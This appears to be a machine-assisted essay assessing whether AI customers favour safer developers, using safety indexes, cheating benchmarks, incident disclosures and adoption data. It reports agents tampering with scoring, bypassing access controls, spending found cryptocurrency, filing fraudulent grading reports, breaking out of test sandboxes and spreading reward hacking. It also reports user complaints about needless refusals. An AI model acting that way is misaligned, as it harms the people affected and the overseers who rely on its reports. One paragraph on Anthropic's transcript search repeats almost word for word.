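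Those reviewers worked on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. The index's Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies. The table shows their results overall and in three of the six domains. "Existential safety" concerns readiness for the most extreme dangers, and "xAI" is SpaceX's AI division.

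| Company | Overall grade (score) | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | D- |
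| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The developers' ranking depends on the domain being graded. Meta came fourth overall, but on current harms it did worse than Z.ai and Alibaba, Chinese developers that both failed on risk assessment. No developer got more than a D+ for existential safety, so someone who cares mainly about catastrophes would see all nine as poor performers, with no clear winner.

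Some scores are also closer than their letter grades suggest. A C+ starts at 2.3. OpenAI, which had received a C+ in the previous edition, missed it by 0.02 and got the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 lower than OpenAI. The scores are therefore better than the grades for comparisons with sales, since a very small change in score can lower the letter grade.

The index is the broadest available measure, but it grades companies, not products. Its scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). They also depend partly on what companies choose to reveal, so a developer that tested thoroughly in secret would get a poor grade. Information sharing accounts for ten of the 37 indicators, more than any other domain, and the reviewers draw on a survey that companies can decline to answer.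 Five leading companies first answered it for the previous edition, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025).

### Testing the models

Outsiders can test models directly instead of relying on what companies say about themselves. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests with 17 benchmarks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method for one of them, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, running each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. The model's score is the share of runs in which it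 cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8 percent of runs. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9 percent for SpaceX's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four open-weight models ranged from 16.6 to 44.1 percent.

One of Google's models cheats nearly eight times as often as another. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 cheated on 14.1 percent of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4.1 percent. A company's overall cheating rate therefore depends on which of its models people use. If Google's customers gave 90 percent of their work to Neon and 10 percent to Flash, and the models behaved as they did in the tests, the models would cheat on about 13 percent of tasks. If the work were split evenly, the rate would be about 35 percent.

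The results do not match the companies' reputations well either. Anthropic has long had the most cautious public image and came first in the AI Safety Index. But OpenAI's best model cheated less than Anthropic's. Less than five months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Google did best on prompt injection. Eastmoney reports that across 15 attacks, the chance that at least one would succeed was 2.3 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 percent for a model from the chipmaker Nvidia. So Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each claim to be the safest developer by choosing a measure that favors it.

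Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which almost reaches Neon's score. Chance could not plausibly explain the gap between Grok 4.7 and Astra. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also makes the questions hard for outsiders to examine. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

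The cheating score may also understate how much agents cheat when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent did so when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A business that runs large teams of agents therefore can't assume that a model's individual score will hold.

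Gray Swan's misuse tests need similar care. They measure the chance that a single attempt to get help with a weapon will get past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, this was 1.4 percent for Astra and 5.7 percent for Neon, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them would have a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95 percent chance against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones, but Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

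None of these tests provides much evidence about precautions against large-scale harm, such as whether a developer would delay a valuable model or could stop a foreign government from stealing it. To judge those precautions, people still have to rely on the index, the companies' own documents and what becomes public when something goes wrong.

### Counting incidents

The number of incidents a developer publishes depends on how hard it looks for them and how much it is willing to reveal. This makes the count an imperfect measure of safety, although incidents seem like the most direct evidence because they happened outside a simulation, or at least to a real company.

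In September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI published six cases under a new reporting policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) points out that the policy is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep cases to itself. There is no industry-wide standard for what developers should report.

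By October 16 OpenAI's list had grown to 19 cases. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although it had questioned whether this was ethical. In another, an agent paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found online. In the most recent case, a model whose job was to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. Forlini reports that most of the cases happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

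Anthropic has published cases too. It searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to real systems, and one of them attacked a real company's website. A developer that never searched its transcripts might have had similar incidents and reported none in good faith.

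Finding such cases takes a lot of work. In an earlier review, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to real systems, and one attacked a real company's website. A developer that never searched its transcripts might have had just as many incidents and sincerely reported none.

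The number of published incidents is the product of four things:

published incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share found × share published

Of these measures, only incidents per use shows how well the models behave. Suppose two developers each run a million agent tasks. The careful one has 20 incidents, finds 18 and publishes them all. The careless one has 100, finds 30 and publishes 3. The careless developer has five times as many incidents, but a customer reading the published lists would think the careful one was six times worse.

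If customers act on such lists, the easiest way for a developer to look safer is to search less or publish less. The market would then favor developers that disclose less, even though disclosure is itself a safety practice. Outside investigators can limit this by finding cases that companies have missed or kept quiet. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for example, catalogues 44 cases in which agents knowingly went against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. But outsiders can list only cases that are publicly visible, and agents do much of their work inside companies.

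Incident reports are still useful for learning how models fail and how long a developer takes to notice the failures. They are a bad way to rank developers unless the developers search equally hard, publish by the same rules and report how much their agents were used. OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's four do not meet those conditions, so they can't show which company is safer.

### Naming the measure, the date and what buyers knew

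Anyone who claims that the market favors safer developers should name the measure of safety, give its date and say whether buyers could have seen it when they chose. "Customers prefer safer AI" leaves out all three. Someone could check a claim such as "Developers with higher scores in the July 2026 AI Safety Index gained more business customers over the next three months," and buyers could at least have read the scores.

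The date of a safety assessment matters because models and grades change quickly. Gray Swan's report on Gemini 4 Neon is dated November 18, 2026, so it cannot describe the models that Google's customers were using in the spring. A table first published in December cannot explain why a business changed suppliers in August. The business may have switched because it noticed its own agents cheating, but a researcher would need evidence of that. If buyers could not see a careful developer's precautions at all, its growth must have some other cause, such as its reputation or the quality of its models.

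## Measuring who gains customers and calculating the direction of selection

To find out whether the market favors safer developers, a researcher also has to measure how fast each developer is growing. The basic measure is the *growth factor*, a firm's size at the end of a period divided by its size at the start. It is the economic counterpart of fitness in biology. A developer that goes from 1,000 customers to 1,500 has a growth factor of 1.5. But size could also mean revenue or users, and AI developers rank differently on each.

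### Two investors, two winners

A developer's *spending share* is the share of all money spent on AI models that goes to that developer. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on AI models in 2025 and OpenAI 27 percent. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), written for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI ahead, with a spending share of about 56 percent.

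Each investor gains if people think the company it backs is winning, and the choice of whom to survey can reverse the ranking without anyone falsifying data. The Andreessen Horowitz survey covered 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and it left out startups that make AI coding tools. Anthropic was strongest in software development, so this omission probably lowered its share.

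Suppose large companies spend $100 million on models, with 56 percent going to OpenAI and 20 percent to Anthropic. Coding startups spend another $100 million, with 10 percent going to OpenAI and 65 percent to Anthropic. An accurate survey of the large companies would show OpenAI far ahead, but an equally accurate survey of both groups would show Anthropic leading by about 43 percent to 33.

Wang and colleagues disclosed their firm's stake and compared their results with outside data. In their survey, 78 percent of companies used OpenAI's models in their regular operations and 44 percent used Anthropic's. In a separate panel of about 1,000 medium and large companies, the figures were around 85 and 55 percent. The panel supports their finding that more big companies used OpenAI, but it can't confirm the spending share because it measured the number of customers, not how much they spent. The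 100 executives surveyed were also not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on the 78 percent figure.

### What sales to businesses leave out

Neither survey covers consumers, among whom OpenAI has a large lead. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by March 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026), far more than Claude. Businesses provided between 40 and 50 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the time, so a study of business customers misses most of it. A user count from one date doesn't show whether consumers were moving toward or away from a developer, so a researcher would also need a count from an earlier date.

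Business records also miss much of Google's AI use. The FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) warns that payment data leave out employees who use free tools such as Gemini and AI features built into other software. An office that gets Gemini with its email and document software might never receive a separate bill for it.

Users of Chinese open-weight models are even harder to count, because a business that runs one on its own computers pays the developer nothing. A business can also pay another company for access to the model. For example, the American software firm Databricks lets its customers run models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, so a business that uses Moonshot's Kimi this way appears in payment records as a customer of Databricks.

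Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and pays bills for American businesses, tries to get around this by counting customers of platforms that offer many models. According to its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), 5.8 percent of businesses that paid for AI used such a platform in June 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January. This share is only a rough proxy for the use of Chinese models, because the platforms sell others too, but it is much higher than DeepSeek's direct adoption rate, which was 0.3 percent in September. Of the platforms' customers, 96.4 percent also used OpenAI or Anthropic.

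Spending shares understate how much cheap models are used, even when the records are complete. If an open-weight model costs a tenth as much as its rivals and does 20 percent of the work, it receives only about 2 percent of the money. Spending share is the right measure for predicting which developer can afford its next model. Assessing harm requires knowing how much work each model does, since a cheap model can delete a file as easily as an expensive one.

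### Ramp's adoption rates

Ramp publishes monthly *adoption rates*, the share of businesses that pay a given developer any amount. The rates can add up to more than 100 percent because a business may pay several developers. Ramp (2026) draws on the receipts, bills and card payments of more than 85,000 American firms rather than on what executives remember or choose to report. Payment data and survey answers can differ widely. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's finding that 55.9 percent of businesses paid for AI in September with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organization regularly used it.

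Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses. Ramp (2025) conceded that businesses choosing its software may also be quicker to buy AI. Its sample has also grown from about 30,000 businesses in 2025, so new kinds of business joining the sample could change adoption rates even if no business changed supplier.

In Ramp's original figures, Anthropic's adoption rate rose from 7.9 percent in April 2025 to 34.4 percent in April 2026. OpenAI's was about 32 percent in both months, although it rose to around 36.5 percent in between. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic had taken the lead for the first time.

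Ramp then changed its method to better capture what businesses spend on the two companies, but did not apply the change to the April announcement. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) gives new May rates of 41 percent for Anthropic, up 2.5 points from April, and 39.5 percent for OpenAI, down 0.1. The revised April rates are therefore 38.5 and 39.6 percent, so by the new method OpenAI was still ahead in April and Anthropic passed it in May. Okta, which has a different sample because it manages employees' logins for businesses, dates the change of leader to March.

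| Month | Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX's AI division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Original | 7.9% | about 32% | |
| January 2026 | Original | 19.5% | 35.9% | |
| April 2026 | Original | 34.4% | 32.3% | |
| April 2026 | Revised (calculated) | 38.5% | 39.6% | |
| May 2026 | Revised | 41.0% | 39.5% | |
| June 2026 | Revised | 42.4% | 39.5% | |
| September 2026 | Revised | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.1% |
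| October 2026 | Revised | 44.8% | 40.6% | 6.3% |

Joining the original figures to the revised ones would make OpenAI appear to gain more than seven points between April and May, even though its rate hardly moved. Growth calculations therefore have to use a single series, the original for the year to April 2026 and the revised one for anything after April.

Small monthly changes are also unreliable within the revised series. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put Anthropic's August rate at 43.8 percent, up about 0.3 points from July, but Ramp later lowered that figure to 43.5 percent, which eliminated the increase. The 2.2-point October rise for SpaceX's AI division is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

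### One month, four growth factors

An adoption rate counts a business that buys one subscription the same as one that spends millions. But Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. A developer could therefore gain thousands of small customers, lose one large one and end up with less revenue.

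Ramp also tracks spending on *tokens*, the short pieces of text that developers use to measure and price their models' work. These figures come from businesses that use Ramp's tool for managing this spending. The table shows growth factors calculated from Ramp's figures for roughly the same month. The two weekly rows compare the week ending September 25 with the week ending October 23.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
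|---|---|---|
| Businesses that paid anything, September to October | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Token spending, September to October | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Token spending, weekly comparison | 1.28 | 0.86 |
| Tokens used, weekly comparison | 1.46 | 1.27 |

Depending on the measure, OpenAI grew by 27 percent, shrank by 14 percent or stayed the same size. Falling prices explain part of the difference, because customers can use more of a model while spending less on it. The two spending measures also give different answers about which company grew faster. A few very large customers can sway a comparison of single weeks, so the monthly figures are probably the better guide to spending. However, they show hardly any difference between the two companies.

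The right measure depends on the purpose. Revenue fits Alchian's argument most closely, since firms need money to survive. Adoption rates are better for studying customers' choices, because one huge contract can't dominate them. A researcher should choose the measure before looking at the results, or report several.

### The Price equation

With a safety measure and a growth measure, a researcher can calculate whether selection made the average customer's supplier safer. The standard tool comes from George Price, an American who worked on evolutionary theory in London and published his equation in 1970. It applies to anything that can grow or shrink, including firms:

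change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is a firm's trait, such as how often its models cheat, and *w* is its growth factor. The bar in *w̄* and the symbol E both mean an average across firms, weighted by each firm's market share at the start of the period, so a developer with half the customers gets half the weight. Δ*z* is the change in a firm's own trait during the period.

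The first term, Cov(*w*, *z*) divided by *w̄*, is the effect of selection. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the *covariance* of growth and the trait. For each firm, we multiply the difference between its growth factor and the average growth factor by the difference between its trait and the average trait, then average the results across firms. The covariance is positive if firms with more of the trait tended to grow faster, and negative if they tended to grow more slowly. Dividing by *w̄* removes the growth of the market as a whole, so a developer that adds customers more slowly than its rivals counts as losing market share.

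The second term, E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*, is the effect of firms changing themselves. It gives more weight to the firms that grew, because more customers experience their changes. If no firm changes, this term is zero.

The equation is true by arithmetic. A firm that starts with a share *q* of the market ends with a share *qw*/*w̄*, so the average trait at the end is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*))/*w̄*. Subtracting the starting average, *z̄*, leaves (E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄*)/*w̄* plus the equation's second term, E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*. E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄* is the covariance of *w* and *z*.

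Suppose two developers start with equal numbers of customers. The careful one's models cheat on 2 percent of tasks and the careless one's on 10 percent, so the average is 6 percent. The careful developer then doubles its customers while the other keeps the same number. Selection lowers the average by 1.3 points, to about 4.7 percent. But if the careful developer also loosens its training as it grows, and its models come to cheat on 6 percent of tasks, the second term adds 2.7 points. The average ends at 7.3 percent, above where it started, even though the more careful developer gained customers.

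This addresses the complaint that Alchian never explained what makes a firm's behavior last. The equation measures how much of the benefit of selection disappears if the behavior fails to last, though it doesn't explain what makes it last either. The equation can't include a developer that enters during the period, because a firm with no starting size has no growth factor, so a researcher has to add the effect of newcomers separately.

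### October 2026

Subtracting the monthly changes that Kharazian reports from Ramp's October figures gives September rates of 43.7 percent for Anthropic, 40.6 percent for OpenAI and 4.1 percent for SpaceX's AI division. The trait in this calculation is the cheating rate that Gray Swan measured for each developer's leading model. A lower cheating rate is better, so a positive covariance means that selection worked against safety.

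| Developer | Share of the three, September | Share of the three, October | Growth factor | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49.4% | 48.9% | 1.03 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 45.9% | 44.3% | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| SpaceX's AI division | 4.6% | 6.9% | 1.54 | 50.9% |

The shares are the adoption rates rescaled to add up to 100 percent. The average cheating rate, weighted by these shares, rises from about 4.8 percent in September to about 5.9 percent in October. The covariance is 1.14 and the average growth factor is 1.037, so the selection term is 1.14/1.037, or 1.1 percentage points, which matches the change in the average. The second term is zero because the calculation holds each developer's cheating rate constant.

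By this measure, the market moved toward models that cheat more. But SpaceX's AI division accounts for about 94 percent of the effect. If we count only Anthropic and OpenAI, the average barely changes, from 2.51 to 2.53 percent. In a sample of 85,000 businesses, an increase of 2.2 points is about 1,900 businesses, some of which may have bought only a subscription or two to try Grok.

The direction of selection for October is the same when the trait is the AI Safety Index's July score instead of the cheating rate. The average score falls slightly, from 2.39 to 2.35. This is expected, because SpaceX's AI division had both the lowest index score and the highest cheating rate of the three developers.

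The result depends much more on how one measures growth. More businesses had started paying for Grok, but SpaceX's share of spending in Ramp's weekly token data fell from 2.5 to 2.2 percent. If those spending shares replace the adoption rates, the average cheating rate rises only from 3.8 to 4.0 percent. It rises because Anthropic gained on OpenAI, while SpaceX's decline pulls the average down.

All these calculations leave out Google, because Ramp's October update gives no adoption rate for it and there is no obvious cheating rate to use. Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1 percent of runs, close to Astra's 0.8 percent, so it matters little which of those two models OpenAI's customers used. Google's models differ much more. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs, more than twice Gemini 4 Neon's rate but less than a third of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. If many businesses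 moved to or from Google in October, the true average could have changed in either direction.

### The year to April 2026

The previous year's much larger shift involved only Anthropic and OpenAI, because SpaceX's AI division was still tiny. In Ramp's original series, Anthropic's growth factor was about 4.4 and OpenAI's was about 1.01. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined total rose from 19.8 to 51.6 percent.

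With two firms, the selection term equals the change in one firm's share multiplied by the difference between the two firms' trait values. Anthropic's share rose by 31.8 percentage points, and its score on the AI Safety Index was 0.38 higher than OpenAI's. Selection therefore raised the score of the average customer's supplier by 0.318 × 0.38, or 0.12, from 2.36 to 2.48. The market appears to have favored safety.

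The result reverses if we define the safer developer by Gray Swan's cheating rates, even with the same customers and growth factors. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 3.3 percentage points more often than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the average cheating rate rises by 0.318 × 3.3, or about 1.0 point, from 1.5 to 2.5 percent.

Another test of cheating reverses the direction of selection again. Constantin reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tasks, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of runs and two Anthropic models in 7.8 to 9.1 percent. If each developer's rate is the average of its models' rates, the market's average cheating rate falls from 11.9 to 10.5 percent.

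| Measure of safety | Anthropic | OpenAI | Average, April 2025 | Average, April 2026 | Apparent direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index score (higher is better) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.36 | 2.48 | Toward safety |
| Gray Swan cheating rate (lower is better) | 4.1% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2.5% | Away from safety |
| UK institute's cheating rate (lower is better) | 8.5% | 12.7% | 11.9% | 10.5% | Toward safety |

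The two cheating tests used different tasks and different generations of models. AISI ran each model 475 times, and chance could easily explain the gap between the two models with the closest cheating rates, 9.1 and 11.4 percent. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes its rates as minimums because the automated monitor may miss some cheating. The models Gray Swan tested are newer, so they are a worse guide to what customers were buying in 2025.

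Two of the three rows favor safety, but that count isn't good evidence that customers do, because with only two firms, every trait on which Anthropic is higher appears to be spreading. For example, "Anthropic" has nine letters and "OpenAI" has six, so the average length of a supplier's name rose from 6.6 letters to 7.5, which doesn't mean that businesses prefer long names. One company's growth relative to another's is a single observation, and we can't tell from it which of the hundreds of differences between them mattered.

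### Few firms and shared customers

Adding a third developer helps only a little, because three firms would still have a one in six chance of growing in exactly the order of their safety scores if safety had nothing to do with growth. With nine firms, the number the AI Safety Index covers, that chance would be about one in 363,000. A perfect match is unrealistic, but nine developers would at least make it possible to distinguish a strong pattern from chance. Ramp's public figures cover only a few of the nine, and two of those, DeepSeek and Mistral, have adoption rates well below 1 percent.

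The calculations also assume that each customer pays only one developer, but most pay more than one. In October, 44.8 percent of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, but only 56.8 percent paid for any AI at all. At least 28.6 percent of businesses therefore paid both, which is nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers and 70 percent of OpenAI's. OpenAI's share of the three-company total fell that month even though its adoption rate did not.

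*Anthropic's breakout month*, by Ramp, found the same pattern in January. About 79 percent of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI, and each company was losing about 4 percent of its customers a month. Ramp concluded that Anthropic was growing mainly because OpenAI's customers were adding a second supplier. A business that adds Claude and keeps ChatGPT has not judged OpenAI to be unsafe, or even inferior. Spending shares show which supplier a business prefers better than adoption rates do, because a business has to divide its budget. A researcher who could follow individual businesses would learn even more by tracking where each one spends its next dollar.

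Timing is an even more serious problem. The index scores date from July 2026 and Gray Swan's rates from the end of the year, but most of Anthropic's growth came earlier. Using one rating for the whole period assumes that the second term of the Price equation, change within firms, is zero, though it may well have been the larger term. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 10 points less often than Claude Opus 5. If all of Anthropic's customers had moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 during October, the average cheating rate for the three developers would have fallen by 4.9 points, more than four times the effect of selection that month. Change within firms can outweigh the movement of customers among them, as it did in the factories that Foster and colleagues studied.

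Better data would fix some of this. A researcher could test each model when it was released, record which models customers used each month, and calculate both terms of the equation using ratings from the right dates. That would show whether customers moved toward safer developers, but not why. The covariance would be the same whether businesses had studied the safety tests or had just wanted a model better at writing software.

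## Separating safety from capability, price and popularity

Anthropic's first business customers were largely engineers and AI enthusiasts, and according to VentureBeat, the company built on that following to reach ordinary offices. It also had a reputation for caution. If it won over the engineers because its models wrote good code, its fast growth doesn't show whether customers reward caution. Statisticians call this *confounding*, which means that another factor, here capability, accompanies the suspected cause and may produce the effect by itself.

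A short equation shows how misleading the result can be. Let a developer's growth factor depend on its safety reputation, *S*, and its capability, *C*:

growth factor = *a* + *bS* + *cC*

The number we want is *b*, the growth that an extra point of reputation brings when capability stays the same. A researcher who compares growth with reputation alone will instead find

*b* + *cd*

where *d* is the average difference in capability between developers one point apart in reputation. If customers ignore safety (*b* = 0), each point of capability adds 0.5 to growth, and *d* is 0.6, then reputation will appear to add 0.3. Confounding can also hide a real reward. If *b* is 0.2 but careful developers lag in capability, so that *d* is −0.4, the two effects cancel out and caution looks worthless.

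Three developers are too few to separate the effect of safety from that of capability by including both in the calculation. The equation would have three unknown numbers and three observations, so it would usually fit perfectly whatever the customers' reasons for choosing a developer. Capability also overlaps with reliability, since a model that doesn't delete its customer's database is both safer and better at its job. Holding capability constant could therefore remove from the estimate the reward that reliable models earn. This is less of a problem for security against theft, which doesn't help with the customer's task.

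Researchers can get further by looking for differences in price, safeguards or models that do not come bundled with everything else about a developer.

| Comparison | What it holds constant | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Equally capable models | Capability, as far as benchmarks measure it | Brand, habit and unmeasured quality |
| One model at different prices | The model's capability and safety training | Differences in speed or service |
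| Choices between imaginary products | Everything the researcher does not vary | Respondents don't spend real money |
| Use before and after a model release | Most lasting features of the market | Other events in the same weeks |

### What buyers say

The simplest approach is to ask customers why they chose a supplier. In Menlo Ventures' 2024 survey, 46 percent of organizations moving to a new model cited security and safety, 44 percent price, 42 percent performance and 41 percent expanded capabilities, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2024). The percentages add up to 173, so respondents could give several reasons, and these figures don't show which one was decisive. The same passage links Anthropic's gains to capability, because businesses switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the newer model became the state of the art.

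By mid-2025 Menlo was reporting that performance drove the choice of provider. BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025) describes a survey of 150 technical leaders, in which only 11 percent of teams had changed provider in the past year and 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. If these percentages cover all 150 respondents, only about 17 teams changed provider, too few to rank their reasons confidently. The two surveys may also describe different decisions. A team that moves from one Claude model to the next, for example, hasn't favored Anthropic over a rival.

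The phrase "security and safety" is ambiguous. To a bank's head of technology, it probably means above all that customer records won't leak and regulators will be satisfied. It may also cover whether the model follows hidden instructions or insults someone, but it is less likely to cover whether the developer would delay releasing a dangerous model. If a survey asked about these separately, a high score for data protection would not be mistaken for evidence that buyers reward safety in general.

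Even when buyers sincerely care about security, their concern may not affect which developer grows. A company might consider only suppliers with strong data protection, find that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all qualify, and then choose the best coding model. Its managers could truthfully cite both security and performance as reasons, but only performance would have decided among the three.

Trust may work in a similar way for individuals. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people with greater trust in AI were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee for an AI service. A one-unit rise in trust multiplied the odds by 1.52, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 60 percent. But among those willing to pay, trust had no detectable effect on how much they would pay. The survey measured trust in AI generally, so it can't show whether people would pay more for a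 service from a developer they trust than for one from its rivals.

### Trusting a product and liking it

An assistant can be the most popular without being the most trusted. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of them, Gemini for 25 percent and Claude for 7 percent. But among those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59 percent put Claude higher, and among those who ranked both Claude and Gemini, 66 percent did. The people who ranked Claude are not typical of all users, since many people had never tried it.

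People who used an assistant were more likely to trust it. Of people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41 percent placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. For ChatGPT, the figures were 54 percent and about 78 percent. The two assistants' users therefore trusted them about equally, and most of the difference between Claude and ChatGPT was among non-users.

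Zou describes trust in Claude as earned through use, but acknowledges that people who already trusted it may have been more likely to adopt it. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by giving randomly chosen people free access to Claude and comparing their trust in it a few months later with that of a group without access.

The same survey suggests that Claude's appeal depends heavily on the task. Claude was the main assistant for 33 percent of coding tasks, nearly five times its overall share. Anthropic has the same reputation whatever the task, so reputation alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Claude's coding ability is a better explanation, although people who write software may also differ from other users in how much they know or care about safety.

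*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a smaller survey that asked more directly why people adopted each assistant. It drew 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through technology forums and professional networks, and most of the paper's comparisons use 237 of them. Users rated the importance of nine reasons on a five-point scale. ChatGPT's users gave their highest rating to its interface (4.06), Claude's to its suitability for their work (3.84) and DeepSeek's to recommendations from other people (4.02).

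Safety was not one of the nine reasons listed, so the survey can't show that users considered it unimportant. The closest option was content policy, which was the top reason among the 26 Grok users. Awan and colleagues think that Grok attracts people who find other assistants too restrictive. Of the 170 respondents who described their main frustration, 26 complained about censorship or needless refusals. Only false answers drew more complaints, with 38. Safeguards seem to have lost developers some goodwill among users who noticed them, but the survey didn't measure whether anyone valued the protection.

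Satisfaction was almost identical for Claude (3.80 out of 5), ChatGPT (3.78) and DeepSeek (3.78). Yet the following summer, Anthropic ranked first in the AI Safety Index and DeepSeek second to last. People can evidently be just as satisfied with a product whose developer does badly on outside measures of safety.

How much people like an assistant also depends on which one they tried first. Users who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while those who had started with another assistant rated it 2.82. Both groups were rating the same product, so the gap can't come from a difference in ChatGPT's safety. People who started elsewhere may have had different needs or expectations.

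Liking a product is different from having evidence that it is trustworthy. Researchers could show a random half of users the results of independent tests for cheating, and see whether they become more willing than the other half to rely on the models that cheat less. If their trust hardly changed, it would probably be based on familiarity or brand rather than on how the models behave.

### Putting a price on data protection

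Zou also ran a choice experiment to prevent confounding. Each respondent saw six pairs of imaginary subscriptions and chose one or neither from each pair. The subscriptions differed in price, whether employees reviewed conversations, whether the developer trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou varied these features independently, so a subscription with better privacy was not also more likely to have a lower price or a familiar name.

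The analysis gives each subscription a score for how attractive it is:

*V* = *b*₁ × human review + *b*₂ × training + *b*₃ × sponsored content + *b*₄ × price

The first three features count as 1 if the subscription has them and 0 if it doesn't. For two subscriptions, A and B, the chance that someone who picks one of them will choose A is

*e*^(*V*_A) / (*e*^(*V*_A) + *e*^(*V*_B))

Researchers find the values of *b* that best match people's choices. Dividing *b*₁ by *b*₄ gives the price increase that would deter people as much as human review does.

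By this measure, avoiding human review was worth $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers $6.46 and keeping conversations out of training $2.97. People disliked having a person read their conversations far more than having a model learn from them. Avoiding human review was worth $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

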